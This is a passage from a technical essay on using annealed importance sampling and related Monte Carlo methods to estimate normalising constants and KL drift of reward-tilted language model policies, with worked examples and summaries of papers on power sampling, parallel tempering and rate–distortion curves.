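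Dividing the tilt into twelve steps of 0.5 puts neighbouring policies only 0.125 nats apart. With exact samples from each policy, the relative variance of a ratio estimate is exp(0.25) − 1 = 0.28 per sample. A hundred samples at each step, 1,200 in all, would give the log-constant with a standard error of about 0.18 nats. But nobody can sample directly from the intermediate policies.

### The algorithm

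Neal (1998) developed annealed importance sampling (AIS) for statistics. It replaces the exact samples with Markov moves. A Markov move chooses the next response at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. The move leaves a policy unchanged if applying it to a response drawn from that policy gives a response with the same distribution. The Metropolis algorithm builds moves that leave the policy unchanged by proposing a change and accepting or rejecting it. The decision uses only ratios of π0(y)·exp(λr(y)), so the unknown normalising constant cancels.

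One run works as follows:

1. Draw a response y0 from the base model and set the log-weight to zero.
2. For each k from 0 to K − 1, add δk·r(yk) to the log-weight. Then apply a Markov move that leaves the tilted policy at λk+1 unchanged, which turns yk into yk+1.
3. Exponentiate the final log-weight to get the weight w of the run.

The estimate of Z(λ) is the average weight over M independent runs. It is correct on average, however poor the moves are. To prove this, let wk be the weight when the run has reached λk, and let h be any function of the response. The claim is that

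E[wk·h(yk)] = Σ_y π0(y) exp(λk·r(y)) h(y) = Z(λk)·E_πλk[h].

At k = 0 the weight is 1 and y0 comes from the base model, so the claim is true. Suppose it holds at some k. The next addition to the log-weight multiplies the quantity being averaged by exp(δk·r(yk)). Because the claim holds for every function, it holds for exp(δk·r)·h, and the exponent in the sum becomes λk+1·r(y). The Markov move then replaces h(y) with the average of h after a move from y. The move leaves the new tilted policy unchanged, so the average of h under that policy stays the same, and the claim holds at k + 1. Setting h = 1 at the last step gives E[w] = Z(λ).

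Setting h = r gives the average reward under the tilted policy as E[w·r(yK)]/E[w]. One set of runs therefore gives estimates of both ψ(λ) and ψ′(λ), which are needed to compute the drift λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ). Because the proof applies at each k, the same runs also give both estimates at every intermediate strength. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) likewise notes that the weight after every stage is an unbiased estimate of that stage's constant.

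The proof does not require yk to follow the tilted policy at λk. If the moves do nothing, the log-weight is λr(y0) and the method reduces to the plain estimator. Poor moves increase the variance of the weights but leave their mean at Z. The logarithm of the average weight is still below log Z in expectation, as with the other estimators.

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, bound log Z from above and below. Their method adds a reverse run, which starts from an exact sample of the final tilted policy and applies the moves in the opposite order. For any sequence of responses, w/Z is the sequence's probability under the reverse run divided by its probability under the forward run. The average log-weight is therefore log Z minus a KL divergence over forward runs, and log Z plus a KL divergence over reverse runs. In the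 Gaussian example, with twelve steps and exact samples throughout, the two averages are 16.5 and 19.5, on either side of the true value, 18. The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target, which is usually unavailable.

### Slow change and the Jarzynski equality

The log-weight of a run is the sum of δk·r(yk). If the samples are exact and independent and the steps become smaller, the variance of this sum shrinks in proportion to 1/K, and its mean approaches an integral. In the limit every run has the same log-weight. The average weight is Z, so

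log Z(λ) = ∫₀^λ E_πs[r] ds.

This is the earlier identity ψ′(λ) = E_πλ[r], integrated from zero. Thermodynamic integration uses it by estimating the average reward at several tilt strengths and integrating numerically. In the three-response example, the average rewards at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0.705, 0.914 and 1.137. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.917, close to the true log-constant of 0.916.

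Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, describe thermodynamic integration as AIS with perfect moves. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) explains that AIS takes the arithmetic average of the weights, while thermodynamic integration in effect takes the geometric average. With twelve steps in the Gaussian example, the log-weights have a mean of 16.5 and a variance of 3. When log-weights are normally distributed, the log of the arithmetic average of the weights equals the mean log-weight plus half the variance, which here gives the correct value of 18. Thermodynamic integration has to remove the same error with finer steps or a better integration rule, and its samples must come from the intermediate policies themselves.

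The method has a long history in physics. John Kirkwood introduced thermodynamic integration in 1935 to calculate free energies, where the free energy F is −log Z in units of thermal energy. In 1997 Jarzynski, in *A nonequilibrium equality for free energy differences*, considered a system in contact with a heat bath while an external parameter changes at a finite speed. The work W done on the system varies from one repetition to the next, but in the same units

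E[exp(−W)] = exp(−ΔF),

whatever the speed. To translate this, give each response the energy −log π0(y) − λr(y). Raising λ by δ while the response stays fixed changes its energy by −δr(y), and this change is the work. Hence W = −log w and ΔF = −log Z, and the Jarzynski equality becomes E[w] = Z. The familiar rule that average work is at least the free energy difference becomes the rule that the average log-weight is at most log Z.

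Jarzynski shows that infinitely slow change gives Kirkwood's method and instantaneous change gives plain importance sampling, which Robert Zwanzig had applied to free energies in 1954. Neal developed AIS independently and published the final version in 2001. He describes Jarzynski's method as essentially the same.

Between the two extremes, the system lags behind its changing target. Guo and colleagues quote an exact formula for a normal distribution whose mean moves at a steady speed, which also covers the Gaussian-reward example. The moves are a Langevin diffusion, which pushes the sample towards higher probability and adds random noise. Here the sample is the reward itself, and the diffusion takes roughly one unit of time to forget its past. If λ rises from 0 to 6 over a time T, the log-weight is normal with mean 18 − B and variance 2B, where

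B = (36/T)·[1 − (1 − exp(−T))/T].

| Time T | Average log-weight | Variance of log-weight | Relative variance of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0 | 36 | about 4 × 10^15 |
| 6 | 13.0 | 10.0 | about 22,000 |
| 12 | 15.3 | 5.5 | 244 |
| 36 | 17.0 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 17.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

At T = 36, a thousand runs give log Z with a standard error of about 0.08 nats. The rewards at the end of the runs still average 5.83 instead of 6, but the weights correct for this lag. At T = 6, the correction depends on a few rare runs. Jarzynski warns more generally that the number of runs needed may become prohibitive once the work fluctuates by much more than the thermal energy, which here means that the log-weight varies by much more than one nat.

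### Choosing the steps, and missing a peak

Neal analyses the number of steps, K, assuming that each move produces an independent sample. The variance of the log-weight is then about σ0²/K, where σ0² depends on the problem and is 36 in the Gaussian example. To balance the extra computation from more steps against the variance they remove, Neal sets K near σ0², which makes the variance of the log-weight about one. If the distribution consists of many independent parts, σ0² grows in proportion to their number. The computation therefore grows linearly with the size of the problem, whereas plain sampling becomes exponentially harder.

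Neal tested the method on a problem with a known answer, annealing from a broad normal distribution in six dimensions to a narrow one, using 200 distributions and 1,000 runs. The average weight was 0.000236, with a standard error of 0.000008, and the true constant was 0.000248. The relative variance of the weights was 1.12. Halving the number of moves at each distribution raised the variance to 2.18, while halving the number of distributions raised it to 2.72. For the same total number of moves, it was better to use more distributions, spaced more closely, with fewer moves at each.

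A second target had two separate peaks, and the narrower one held two thirds of the probability. Early in a run, when the distribution was still broad, the narrow peak had almost no influence. By the time its influence had grown, the moves could no longer cross between the peaks. Only 27 of 1,000 runs ended in the narrow peak. Their large weights made up for this, and the estimate was 0.000766 with a standard error of 0.000127, against a true value of 0.000744. Using two or four times as many distributions made little difference, because it did not increase the number of runs that ended in the narrow peak.

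With 100 runs instead of 1,000, Neal would have had about a 7% chance of missing the narrow peak altogether. He simulated this case with 100 runs that had ended in the other peak, and obtained an estimate of 0.000228 with an apparent standard error of 0.000020. The log-constant was 1.2 nats too low, and it was impossible to tell this from the sample. In the earlier example, the trained model caused the same kind of error because it had stopped producing geometric solutions.

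Right-or-wrong rewards are difficult for a similar reason. All wrong responses have the same reward, so a gradual tilt doesn't guide a run towards a correct response, and the run can only find one by chance. If no run finds one, the estimated log-constant is zero, just as it is when plain sampling finds none.

### Tracing a rate–distortion curve

Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models*, used AIS to trace a curve of tilted distributions. They studied image generators, neural networks that turn a vector of random numbers z, called the latent code, into an image f(z). The latent code is drawn from a fixed prior distribution p(z), usually a standard normal. They asked how closely each generator can reproduce a given image x, and how unusual a latent code it needs to do so.

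They measure closeness by the distortion d(x, f(z)), which in most of the experiments is the squared difference between the pixels. The rate is the KL divergence from the distribution of latent codes chosen for x to the prior. In information theory it is the length of the description needed to specify the code. For each distortion, the rate–distortion curve gives the lowest possible rate. The distributions on the curve are

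p(z)·exp(−λd(x, f(z)))/Z(λ),

which is a base distribution tilted by a reward, with the negative distortion as the reward.

| Image generator | Language model |
|---|---|
| Image x to reproduce | Prompt x |
| Latent code z | Response y |
| Prior p(z) | Base model π0 |
| Negative distortion | Reward |
| Rate | Drift of the tilted policy |
| Lowest rate for a given distortion | Required drift for a given average reward |

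If D is the average distortion, the rate is −log Z(λ) − λD, which is the formula λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ) with the sign of the reward reversed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula to compare how far a randomised version of best-of-n sampling and the tilted policy each drift from the base language model.

AIS usually uses its intermediate distributions only to reach the target, but here they are exactly the distributions on the rate–distortion curve. At each tilt strength, Huang and colleagues average the weights to estimate Z, take the weighted average of the distortions, and combine the two to estimate the rate. Estimating the whole curve takes about as much computation as estimating Z at the final strength alone.

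### The bound on the curve

Huang and colleagues prove that the expected rate and expected distortion from this procedure form a point on or above the true curve. Suppose one of the M latent codes at some step is selected with probability proportional to its weight. The selected code's distribution, like any other, cannot have a lower rate than the curve allows at its distortion. The distortion estimate is unbiased for this distribution. The expected value of the rate estimate is a KL divergence over the complete history of all M runs, which cannot be smaller than the divergence for the selected code alone.

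For a language model, the same theorem would give an upper bound on the drift required for a given average reward, but not on the drift of the tilted policy at a given λ. The earlier hard prompt, with a success rate of 0.01 and β = 0.1, shows the difference. Suppose we use the simplest case of AIS, with eight base-model responses and no moves. Usually all eight are wrong, so the estimated success rate and drift are both zero. That combination of reward and drift is possible, but the tilted policy at this λ has a drift of 4.56 nats.

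If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 99.97% and the estimated drift is 2.08 nats, but that success rate requires about 4.6 nats. A single estimate can therefore fall below the true curve. Over many repetitions, the average success rate is 7.7% and the average drift is 0.16 nats. That success rate requires 0.09 nats, so the bound holds for the averages.

The figure of 2.08 is almost exactly log 8. Without Markov moves, the estimated drift equals the KL divergence from the normalised weights to equal weights, which cannot exceed log M. An estimate from forty base-model samples could therefore never exceed 3.7 nats, however large the true drift. Markov moves remove this limit because the runs can reach responses that were not in the original sample.

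### Checks, cost and results

The experiments covered three families of generator. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) learn to encode and reconstruct images, with a KL penalty that keeps the codes close to the prior. Adversarial autoencoders (AAEs) also reconstruct images, but use a second network to match the codes to the prior. Huang and colleagues trained all three on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with latent codes of 2 to 100 numbers. They also trained four kinds of GAN on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

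The exact curve has a formula for a VAE with a linear network, and the AIS curve agreed closely with it. The other generators have no such formula, so Huang and colleagues compared forward and reverse runs on simulated images. With squared error as the distortion, the tilt factor has the same form as the density of Gaussian pixel noise. If one draws a latent code from the prior, generates its image and adds noise of the matching strength, the code is an exact sample from the tilted prior for that noisy image, so a reverse run can start from it.

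The largest gap between the lower and upper bounds on log Z was 0.537 nats for VAEs and AAEs, and 3.724 nats for GANs. Huang and colleagues call these bounds tight. A gap of 3.7 nats would be more of a problem for language models, since the GPT-2 model in the experiment by Amini and colleagues drifted by only 6.76 nats in total. The check also used simulated images, and Grosse and colleagues say that such a test gives a rough indication of accuracy on similar real data but does not guarantee it.

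This accuracy took a great deal of computation. For latent codes of up to ten numbers, Huang and colleagues used 60,000 intermediate distributions and evaluated the curve at 2,000 of them. They did 40 runs for each of 50 images. Each move was a step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the log-probability through 20 small substeps before accepting or rejecting the result. Each image therefore required about 48 million gradient evaluations. An MNIST curve took four to seven hours on a P100 graphics processor. Codes of 100 numbers needed more steps (the paper gives both 160,000 and 1,600,000) and around seven days, as did each CIFAR-10 experiment.

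The moves also needed tuning. Adjusting them during a run would break the assumptions of the proof, so Huang and colleagues tuned the step size and other settings in a preliminary run, aiming to accept 65% of proposals. They then fixed the settings and started again with new random numbers. The two runs gave very similar curves.

AIS clearly outperformed a learned approximation. Huang and colleagues trained a network to output a distribution of latent codes for each image and tilt strength, much as reward training produces a policy that approximates the tilted one. Both methods give upper bounds on the curve, so the lower result is more accurate. The AIS result was lower for VAEs and far lower for GANs. The learned approximation also ranked the GANs wrongly, placing the one with 100 latent numbers below the smaller ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to tilted distributions with many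 separate peaks, which the network could not represent.

They also showed why a whole curve is more informative than the constant at one tilt strength. They damaged a VAE by replacing most of its prior with a much broader distribution, so that it generated mainly garbage. If 1% of the original prior remains, Z is still at least 1% of its former value, so log Z falls by at most 4.6 nats. The log-likelihood, which is log Z at one strength, barely changed, and neither did the high-rate end of the curve, but distortion at low rates was much worse. Blurring the generator's output instead increased distortion at high rates and slightly reduced it at low rates.

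### From latent codes to responses

For a language model, an annealed curve would give the drift required to reach each average reward, and we wouldn't have to choose a value of λ in advance. The surplus would be the trained policy's measured drift minus the curve's value at that policy's average reward. With the normally distributed rewards from above, a trained policy that averages four standard deviations above the base model needs a drift of 4²/2 = 8 nats. If it has drifted by 11 nats, the surplus is 3 nats. The estimated curve tends to lie too high, so this method would tend to understate the surplus. If the curve were half a nat too high, the estimated surplus would be 2.5 nats.

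Using several prompts is no harder in principle than using one. Huang and colleagues average the rates and distortions of their 50 images at each tilt strength, which traces the best trade-off for the whole set. The same averaging works for prompts because the penalised objective treats each prompt separately.

Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo (2026), in *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models*, study a case closer to reward training. They derive a Jarzynski equality for image generators that gradually turn noise into a picture, with the base model tilted by exp(r). If the reward starts at zero for pure noise and reaches full strength at the finished image, the average weight over the generation trajectories equals Z. An additional force can steer the trajectories to reduce their lag without changing that average. They do not test the formula, because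 they use a different training method in their Stable Diffusion experiments and leave the thermodynamic methods to future work.

Both applications depend on continuous variables. A small change in a latent code usually changes the image slightly, and the gradient of the distortion shows which small changes would reduce the distortion. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs this gradient to make large moves that still have a good chance of being accepted. The tokens of a response are discrete, so no such gradient exists between responses, and replacing a single word can make a sentence ungrammatical or a proof wrong. The same proof shows that the average weight equals Z for text, but sampling text requires a different kind of Markov move.

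## Annealing over text: moves, paths and cost

For text, annealing needs a Markov move that turns one whole response into another and leaves the current tilted policy unchanged. It also needs a path of distributions close enough together that the moves can adjust samples from one to the next. Whether annealing beats plain sampling depends on how many tokens the moves have to generate.

### Rewriting a whole response

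The simplest move draws a fresh response from the base model and accepts it with probability min(1, exp(λ(r′ − r))), where r is the reward of the current response and r′ that of the proposed one. Otherwise the chain keeps the current response for another step. This is a Metropolis–Hastings move, a version of the Metropolis algorithm that corrects for proposals being more likely in one direction than the other. Here the correction cancels the base-model probabilities, so the acceptance probability depends on the two responses only through their rewards.

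The move is valid at every λ, but it becomes very slow as λ grows. The chance of leaving a response y is at most the average of exp(λ(r′ − r)) over base-model responses, which equals Z(λ)·exp(−λr), or π0(y)/πλ(y). This bound is the inverse of the importance weight, so it is around exp(−drift) for a typical response from the tilted policy. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards and λ = 6, the drift is 18 nats. A chain at the typical reward of 6 accepts about one proposal in 116 million, while plain sampling needs around 66 million responses. Any gain from annealing must therefore come from local moves, which keep part of the current response.

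### Resampling the end of a response

Language models write from left to right, so the easiest local move keeps the beginning of a response and generates a new ending. *QUEST* (2024) introduced this move for machine translation, with a target proportional to exp(r/β) alone, without the base model. *Sample, Don't Search* aims the same move at the tilted policy, in a method called QAlign. Each step works as follows:

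1. Choose a position i uniformly at random in the current response y.
2. Keep the tokens before i and let the base model write the rest, which gives y′.
3. Accept y′ with probability min(1, exp(λ(r′ − r))·|y|/|y′|), where |y| is the number of tokens in y.

The rule includes the length ratio because any given position is less likely to be chosen in a longer response. It uses only rewards and lengths, so QAlign also works with models available only through an API. Estimating an average reward from the chain requires counting the current response again each time the chain rejects a proposal.

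If we ignore the length ratio, the earlier argument about acceptance also applies to the ending alone. The chance of replacing a typical ending is around exp(−d), where d is the drift of the tilted policy over that ending, given the tokens before it. If every part of a response contributes equally and independently to the normally distributed reward, the 18 nats are spread evenly. At the typical reward, the chain then accepts a new final tenth about 11% of the time and a new second half about once in 14,000 attempts.

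The first token can change only if the cut falls before it, and the proposal is then an entirely new response. At a strong tilt, the chain therefore changes the opening of a response about as rarely as the simplest move does. Annealing helps because the opening can still change at the early, weaker tilts, but a run then keeps the opening it had when the tilt became strong.

*Sample, Don't Search* avoids this problem by tuning β on 128 grade-school mathematics problems so that the chain accepts about half of its proposals. This gives β = 1 for one reward model and β = 0.5 for another. With the second reward model and 1,024 sampled solutions per problem, the paper's method, QAlign, averaged 67.1% on five benchmarks, against 53.5% for best-of-n and 65.6% for majority voting with a DPO-trained version of the model. Someone measuring drift usually cannot choose β this way, because the training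 run has already fixed it.

If a trained policy q exists, it is a better source of endings. The acceptance probability then becomes min(1, exp(ℓ(y′) − ℓ(y))·|y|/|y′|), where ℓ(y) is again λr(y) − log[q(y)/π0(y)]. If q is close to the tilted policy, ℓ is nearly constant and the chain accepts most proposals of similar length. However, the chain still rarely visits kinds of responses that q no longer produces.

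### Experiments with power sampling

Most experiments with such moves use a different target. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the base model's distribution raised to a power α, without any external reward. In the notation used here, this is a tilted policy with reward log π0(y) and tilt strength λ = α − 1, so their choice of α = 4 means λ = 3.

The algorithm builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, it makes ten Metropolis–Hastings moves. Each move picks a cut point uniformly at random in the text so far and proposes a new ending from there. The base model generates these endings at temperature 1/α, which sharpens each next-token distribution and brings the proposals closer to the target. For N moves per block, T tokens and blocks of B tokens, the expected number of generated tokens is about N·T²/(4B). For an average response of 679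 tokens, this is 8.84 times as many as ordinary sampling generates. Because the number grows with the square of the response length, a response of 3,072 tokens would require 40 times as many as ordinary sampling.

On MATH500, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that GRPO training achieved. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. However, sampling at the lower temperature alone reached 69.0% on MATH500, so the Markov moves account for less than a quarter of the gain there. Accuracy stopped improving after about ten moves per block, but the chain may not have reached its target by then, since accuracy would also stop improving if the chain were stuck in one region.

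*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found much less benefit with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 2022–2024 problems, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%. On the 2025 problems, power sampling scored 13.8% and ordinary sampling 9.6%, but always choosing the most likely next token scored 13.3%. Power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Language models often give repetitive text a high probability, so some of these failures may come from the target distribution rather than from poor sampling.

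Several papers from 2026 try to make the chain move faster. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, argue that a solution contains a few consequential choices, such as the method of proof, and that uniform cuts seldom revisit the early ones. They cut where the entropy of the next-token distribution jumps, and add a factor to the acceptance rule to keep the target distribution unchanged. When they resampled from positions with large jumps, an average of 63% of the 16 final answers were distinct, compared with 47% for positions with small jumps. Cutting at entropy jumps improved accuracy on MATH500 over uniform cuts for all five models, by 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also focus moves on high-entropy positions and skip blocks where the model's uncertainty is low.

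Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, the number of moves needed grows with the number of choices in a response, not its length. With uniform cuts, the number is at least on the order of T/b, where b is the position of the first choice. But the theorem assumes that the target gives all possible responses the same probability to within a factor exp(η), and that the proposals nearly match the target. Its bound contains a factor exp(2η). Under a strong reward tilt, η can be large, so the bound can again become exponentially large.

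Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, run several chains at once, each at a different power, and let neighbouring chains swap responses. This technique is called parallel tempering or replica exchange. For reward tilts, the chains at λk and λk+1 would swap with probability

min(1, exp[(λk+1 − λk)(r(yk) − r(yk+1))]),

where yk and yk+1 are their current responses. A swap needs no new tokens, and each chain keeps its own target. A good opening that a weakly tilted chain finds can thus reach a strongly tilted chain, which would hardly ever find it alone. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to reward-tilted image generators.

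With Qwen3-8B and equal computation, the linked chains scored 88.0% on MATH500 and 78.3% on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. A single longer chain scored 85.6% and 75.3%, and the same number of chains without swaps scored 86.0% and 76.7%. The AIME difference between chains with and without swaps is about one problem in 60. Four chains needed 3.7 times the cache memory of one.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues also found an error in earlier power samplers that matters more for estimating constants than for answering questions. Those samplers regenerate an ending only up to the current length of the response, so a move can shorten a response, but no later move in that block can lengthen it. In a two-token example, the chain's distribution ends up at a total variation distance of 1/2 from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, however long it runs. The proof that the average annealing weight equals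 Z requires moves that leave each target unchanged, so it would not hold for a sampler with this error. Letting every proposal run to the full permitted length fixes the error.

These papers evaluate their samplers mainly by answer accuracy and do not estimate normalising constants. A rough calculation shows when annealing might be worth using to estimate them. Suppose a run uses 200 tilt strengths with one suffix move at each. Cutting at a uniformly random point regenerates half of the response on average, so one run generates about as many tokens as 100 full responses, and 100 runs generate about as many as 10,000. By the sampling law of Chatterjee and Diaconis, 10,000 plain samples are enough for a drift of roughly 9 nats. For smaller drifts, plain sampling is simpler, probably takes less compute and needs about half as many reward scores. For larger drifts, annealing can do better, but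 only if 200 moves are enough to keep the samples close to the changing target distribution.

### Three possible paths

The path used so far, which raises the tilt strength from zero to λ, is what statisticians call a geometric path. Each distribution on it is a normalised, weighted geometric average of the two end distributions, because π0^(1−s)·πλ^s is proportional to π0·exp(sλr) for any s between 0 and 1. Exact samples from the distributions along this path would greatly reduce the number of samples needed. With normally distributed rewards and steps of 0.5, doubling λ from 6 to 12 raises the number of exact samples needed for the same accuracy from 1,200 to 4,800, while the number needed for plain sampling rises from about exp(18) to exp(72), or 2 × 10^31. According to Guo, Tao and Chen, Chehab and colleagues (2023) compared paths for thermodynamic integration by their error in the limit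 of many samples, and also found an advantage for the geometric path. For text, this advantage depends on moves that come close to producing exact samples.

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, anneal by length instead, from an empty text to a complete response. They report that acceptance drops sharply when a chain has to rewrite a large part of a response, and use shorter texts as checkpoints to avoid this. Their replica-exchange method scaled better than Karan and Du's sampler on MATH500, but picking the most likely of several independent responses did even better. Annealing a reward by length also requires a score for unfinished text, which most reward models do not provide.

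A trained policy q gives a second path, the geometric path between π0 and q. If q is exactly the tilted policy, this is the same as the reward path. The geometric path has a practical advantage, because a developer can sample directly from an approximation to each intermediate distribution. At every token, the developer adds (1 − s) times the base model's log-probabilities to s times the trained model's, then renormalises over the vocabulary. Decoding-time realignment mixes logits in this way to strengthen or weaken a trained model's behaviour without retraining it.

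Renormalising token by token gives a different result from renormalising over whole responses. Karan and Du show this with a small example in which probabilities are raised to a power. Suppose a model produces only *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, in the proportions 8 : 5 : 5. If we square the probabilities of whole responses and renormalise, *a* comes first 56% of the time, because *ab* is the most likely response. If we square and renormalise each next-token distribution instead, *a* comes first 39% of the time, because *b* is the more likely first token.

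Importance weights correct this error exactly in estimates of Z, as they do for samples from q. If ms(y) is the probability that the mixed model assigns to a response y, the average of π0(y)·exp(sλr(y))/ms(y) over the mixed model's samples is Z(sλ). Taking the logarithm gives log Z(sλ) at every intermediate strength without Markov moves.

However, the mixture gives too little probability to outputs that q rarely produces. In the earlier mathematics problem with geometric and algebraic solutions, suppose the trained model writes the geometric one once in a million attempts. Halfway along the path, at s = 0.5, the geometric average gives that solution a probability of about 0.1%, while the tilted policy at half strength gives it 65%.

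### Training as a path

Training itself could supply a third path. The argument is a derivation and depends on an idealised form of training. Suppose that training proceeds in rounds of policy mirror descent, the scheme behind Kimi's rule, and that every round performs the exact update. Let τ be the KL penalty coefficient for moving away from the previous round's policy. Then

π1 ∝ π0·exp(r/τ), π2 ∝ π1·exp(r/τ) ∝ π0·exp(2r/τ),

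and after T rounds the policy is proportional to π0·exp(Tr/τ). Every saved checkpoint would be a tilted policy, and checkpoint t would have tilt strength t/τ. The average of exp(r/τ) over its responses would estimate Z((t+1)/τ)/Z(t/τ), and multiplying these ratios would give the final constant. The developer has already paid for the checkpoints, and each one generates independent samples.

A further penalty with coefficient β for moving away from the original base model changes the spacing of the checkpoints but not the path they follow. If a checkpoint has tilt strength λt, the next one has (τλt + 1)/(τ + β). The strengths then rise towards a limit of 1/β.

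Inexact updates are a bigger problem. On the hard prompt, one ideal round of Kimi's rule reaches a tilt strength of only 3.55 instead of the nominal 10. Treating this checkpoint as the tilted policy at λ = 10 would give an estimate of 8.65 for log[Z(20)/Z(10)], when the true value is 10.00. Real training adds further errors because it takes a limited number of gradient steps, uses the same weights for every prompt, and may clip the updates. GRPO also divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so the effective tilt strength varies between prompts and changes as the model improves.

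A developer can check whether a checkpoint qt is a tilted policy by plotting log[qt(y)/π0(y)] against r(y) for many responses to one prompt. For a tilted policy, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the tilt strength. If they scatter, the checkpoint's responses need importance weights, as responses from any other trained policy do. The plot cannot reveal a kind of response that is missing from the sample.

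### What theory says about the cost

Guo, Tao and Chen prove bounds on the computation annealing needs that depend on a measure of the path's length called the action. At each point on the path, they measure how fast the distribution is changing by how far its probability has to move, then square this speed and add it up along the path. The action is large if much of the probability must move a long distance in a short time.

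Their first bound concerns an idealised process that follows the path in continuous time. A single run estimates Z to within a relative error ε, with probability at least 3/4, if it lasts 32·(action)/ε², so halving ε makes the run four times as long. Their second bound covers AIS as run on a computer, in discrete steps. Its main term grows with the number of dimensions, the square of the action and 1/ε⁴, so halving the error can take 16 times as many steps. Neither bound requires the target to have a single peak.

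The action can be enormous. For an equal mixture of two normal distributions a distance m apart, Guo, Tao and Chen prove that a common form of the geometric path has an action at least of order m⁴·exp(m²/40). Increasing m from 20 to 40 multiplies the exponential factor by about 10^13. The path starts near one peak and gives the other hardly any probability until late, when half of the total must cross the gap almost at once. Their bounds are upper limits on the computation needed, so a large action suggests that annealing may fail but does not prove that it will.

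AIS did fail in their experiment. For a mixture of four normal distributions in two dimensions, it estimated Z at 0.2042 of its true value, which made the log-constant 1.6 nats too low. Repeated estimates still agreed closely, with a standard deviation of only 0.0008. Thermodynamic integration gave 0.2427 of the true value. A method that gradually removes noise from samples, as image generators do, gave 1.0001 with a standard deviation of 0.085. It follows a path with a much smaller action, but has to estimate the direction of each step, which can take a lot of computation.

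The theory of Guo, Tao and Chen applies only to continuous spaces, so it gives no bound for text. A comparable theory for language models would have to define the distance between two texts by the moves available to the chain. Two proofs that share most of their words might then be far apart, if they differ in the first line and the chain has to rewrite everything after it.

### Sampling the target is not enough

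Guo, Tao and Chen cite a 1986 result by Jerrum and colleagues that, for discrete problems, a fast sampling algorithm implies a fast algorithm for estimating normalising constants, and the reverse. The result covers problems that break down into smaller problems of the same kind, and the sampler must also work on those smaller problems. Good samples from the final target alone are not enough to estimate the constant.

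Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, where they estimate how often a diffusion-based climate model produces extreme heat and drought. They tilt the model towards the rare event, whose probability is then the product of the tilted target's normalising constant and an average over the normalised target. Samples from the target are enough to estimate only the average, so they estimate the constant from importance weights accumulated while steering the samples from noise to finished output. For events with probabilities between 10^−3 and 10^−5, this was 9 to 1,413 times as efficient as plain sampling.

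Since the base model is already normalised, the average of exp(−λr) over responses from the tilted policy is exactly 1/Z(λ), but this average depends mainly on responses that the tilted policy rarely produces. For the hard prompt with p = 0.01 and λ = 20, wrong responses contribute 99% of the average, yet only about one tilted response in five million is wrong. A thousand exact samples from the tilted policy would almost certainly all be correct, and the formula would then give a log-constant of 20 instead of 15.4. The intermediate distributions provide the connection to the base model that the estimate needs.

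### A hidden kind of response

Even a valid move and a finely divided path can miss most of the constant. Suppose that one kind of response has a base probability of exp(−20), about one in 485 million, and a reward of 3, while every other response has a reward of 0. Then

Z(λ) = 1 − exp(−20) + exp(3λ − 20).

The rare kind has almost no influence until 3λ approaches 20, then takes over around λ = 6.7.

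| Tilt strength λ | Log-constant | Share of the rare kind under the tilted policy | Drift of the tilted policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 12% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.31 | 73% | 14.0 |
| 8 | 4.02 | 98% | 19.6 |
| 10 | 10.00 | above 99.9% | 20.0 |

As with right-or-wrong rewards, a run can only find the rare kind of response by luck. The chance that any of 1,000 runs of 200 moves each finds it is at most 200,000·exp(−20), or 0.04%. If none does, the estimated log-constant and drift are zero at every strength, with no spread between runs. Swapping responses between chains does not help, because no chain has a response of the rare kind to pass on. The average weight is still correct in expectation, since a run that starts with the rare kind has a weight of exp(30) at λ = 10, but such a run is very unlikely.

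The error is even harder to notice in a more realistic version, where the rewards of the other responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. If a chain misses the rare kind, its estimate of the log-constant rises smoothly to 4.5 at λ = 10, and its average reward rises linearly to 0.9. The true values at λ = 10 are 10.0 for the log-constant and close to 3 for the average reward. Separate runs will still agree with each other, and finer steps will give the same wrong result.

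Local moves can help if partial progress towards such a response earns some reward, which is not the case for a password or the answer to a hard puzzle.

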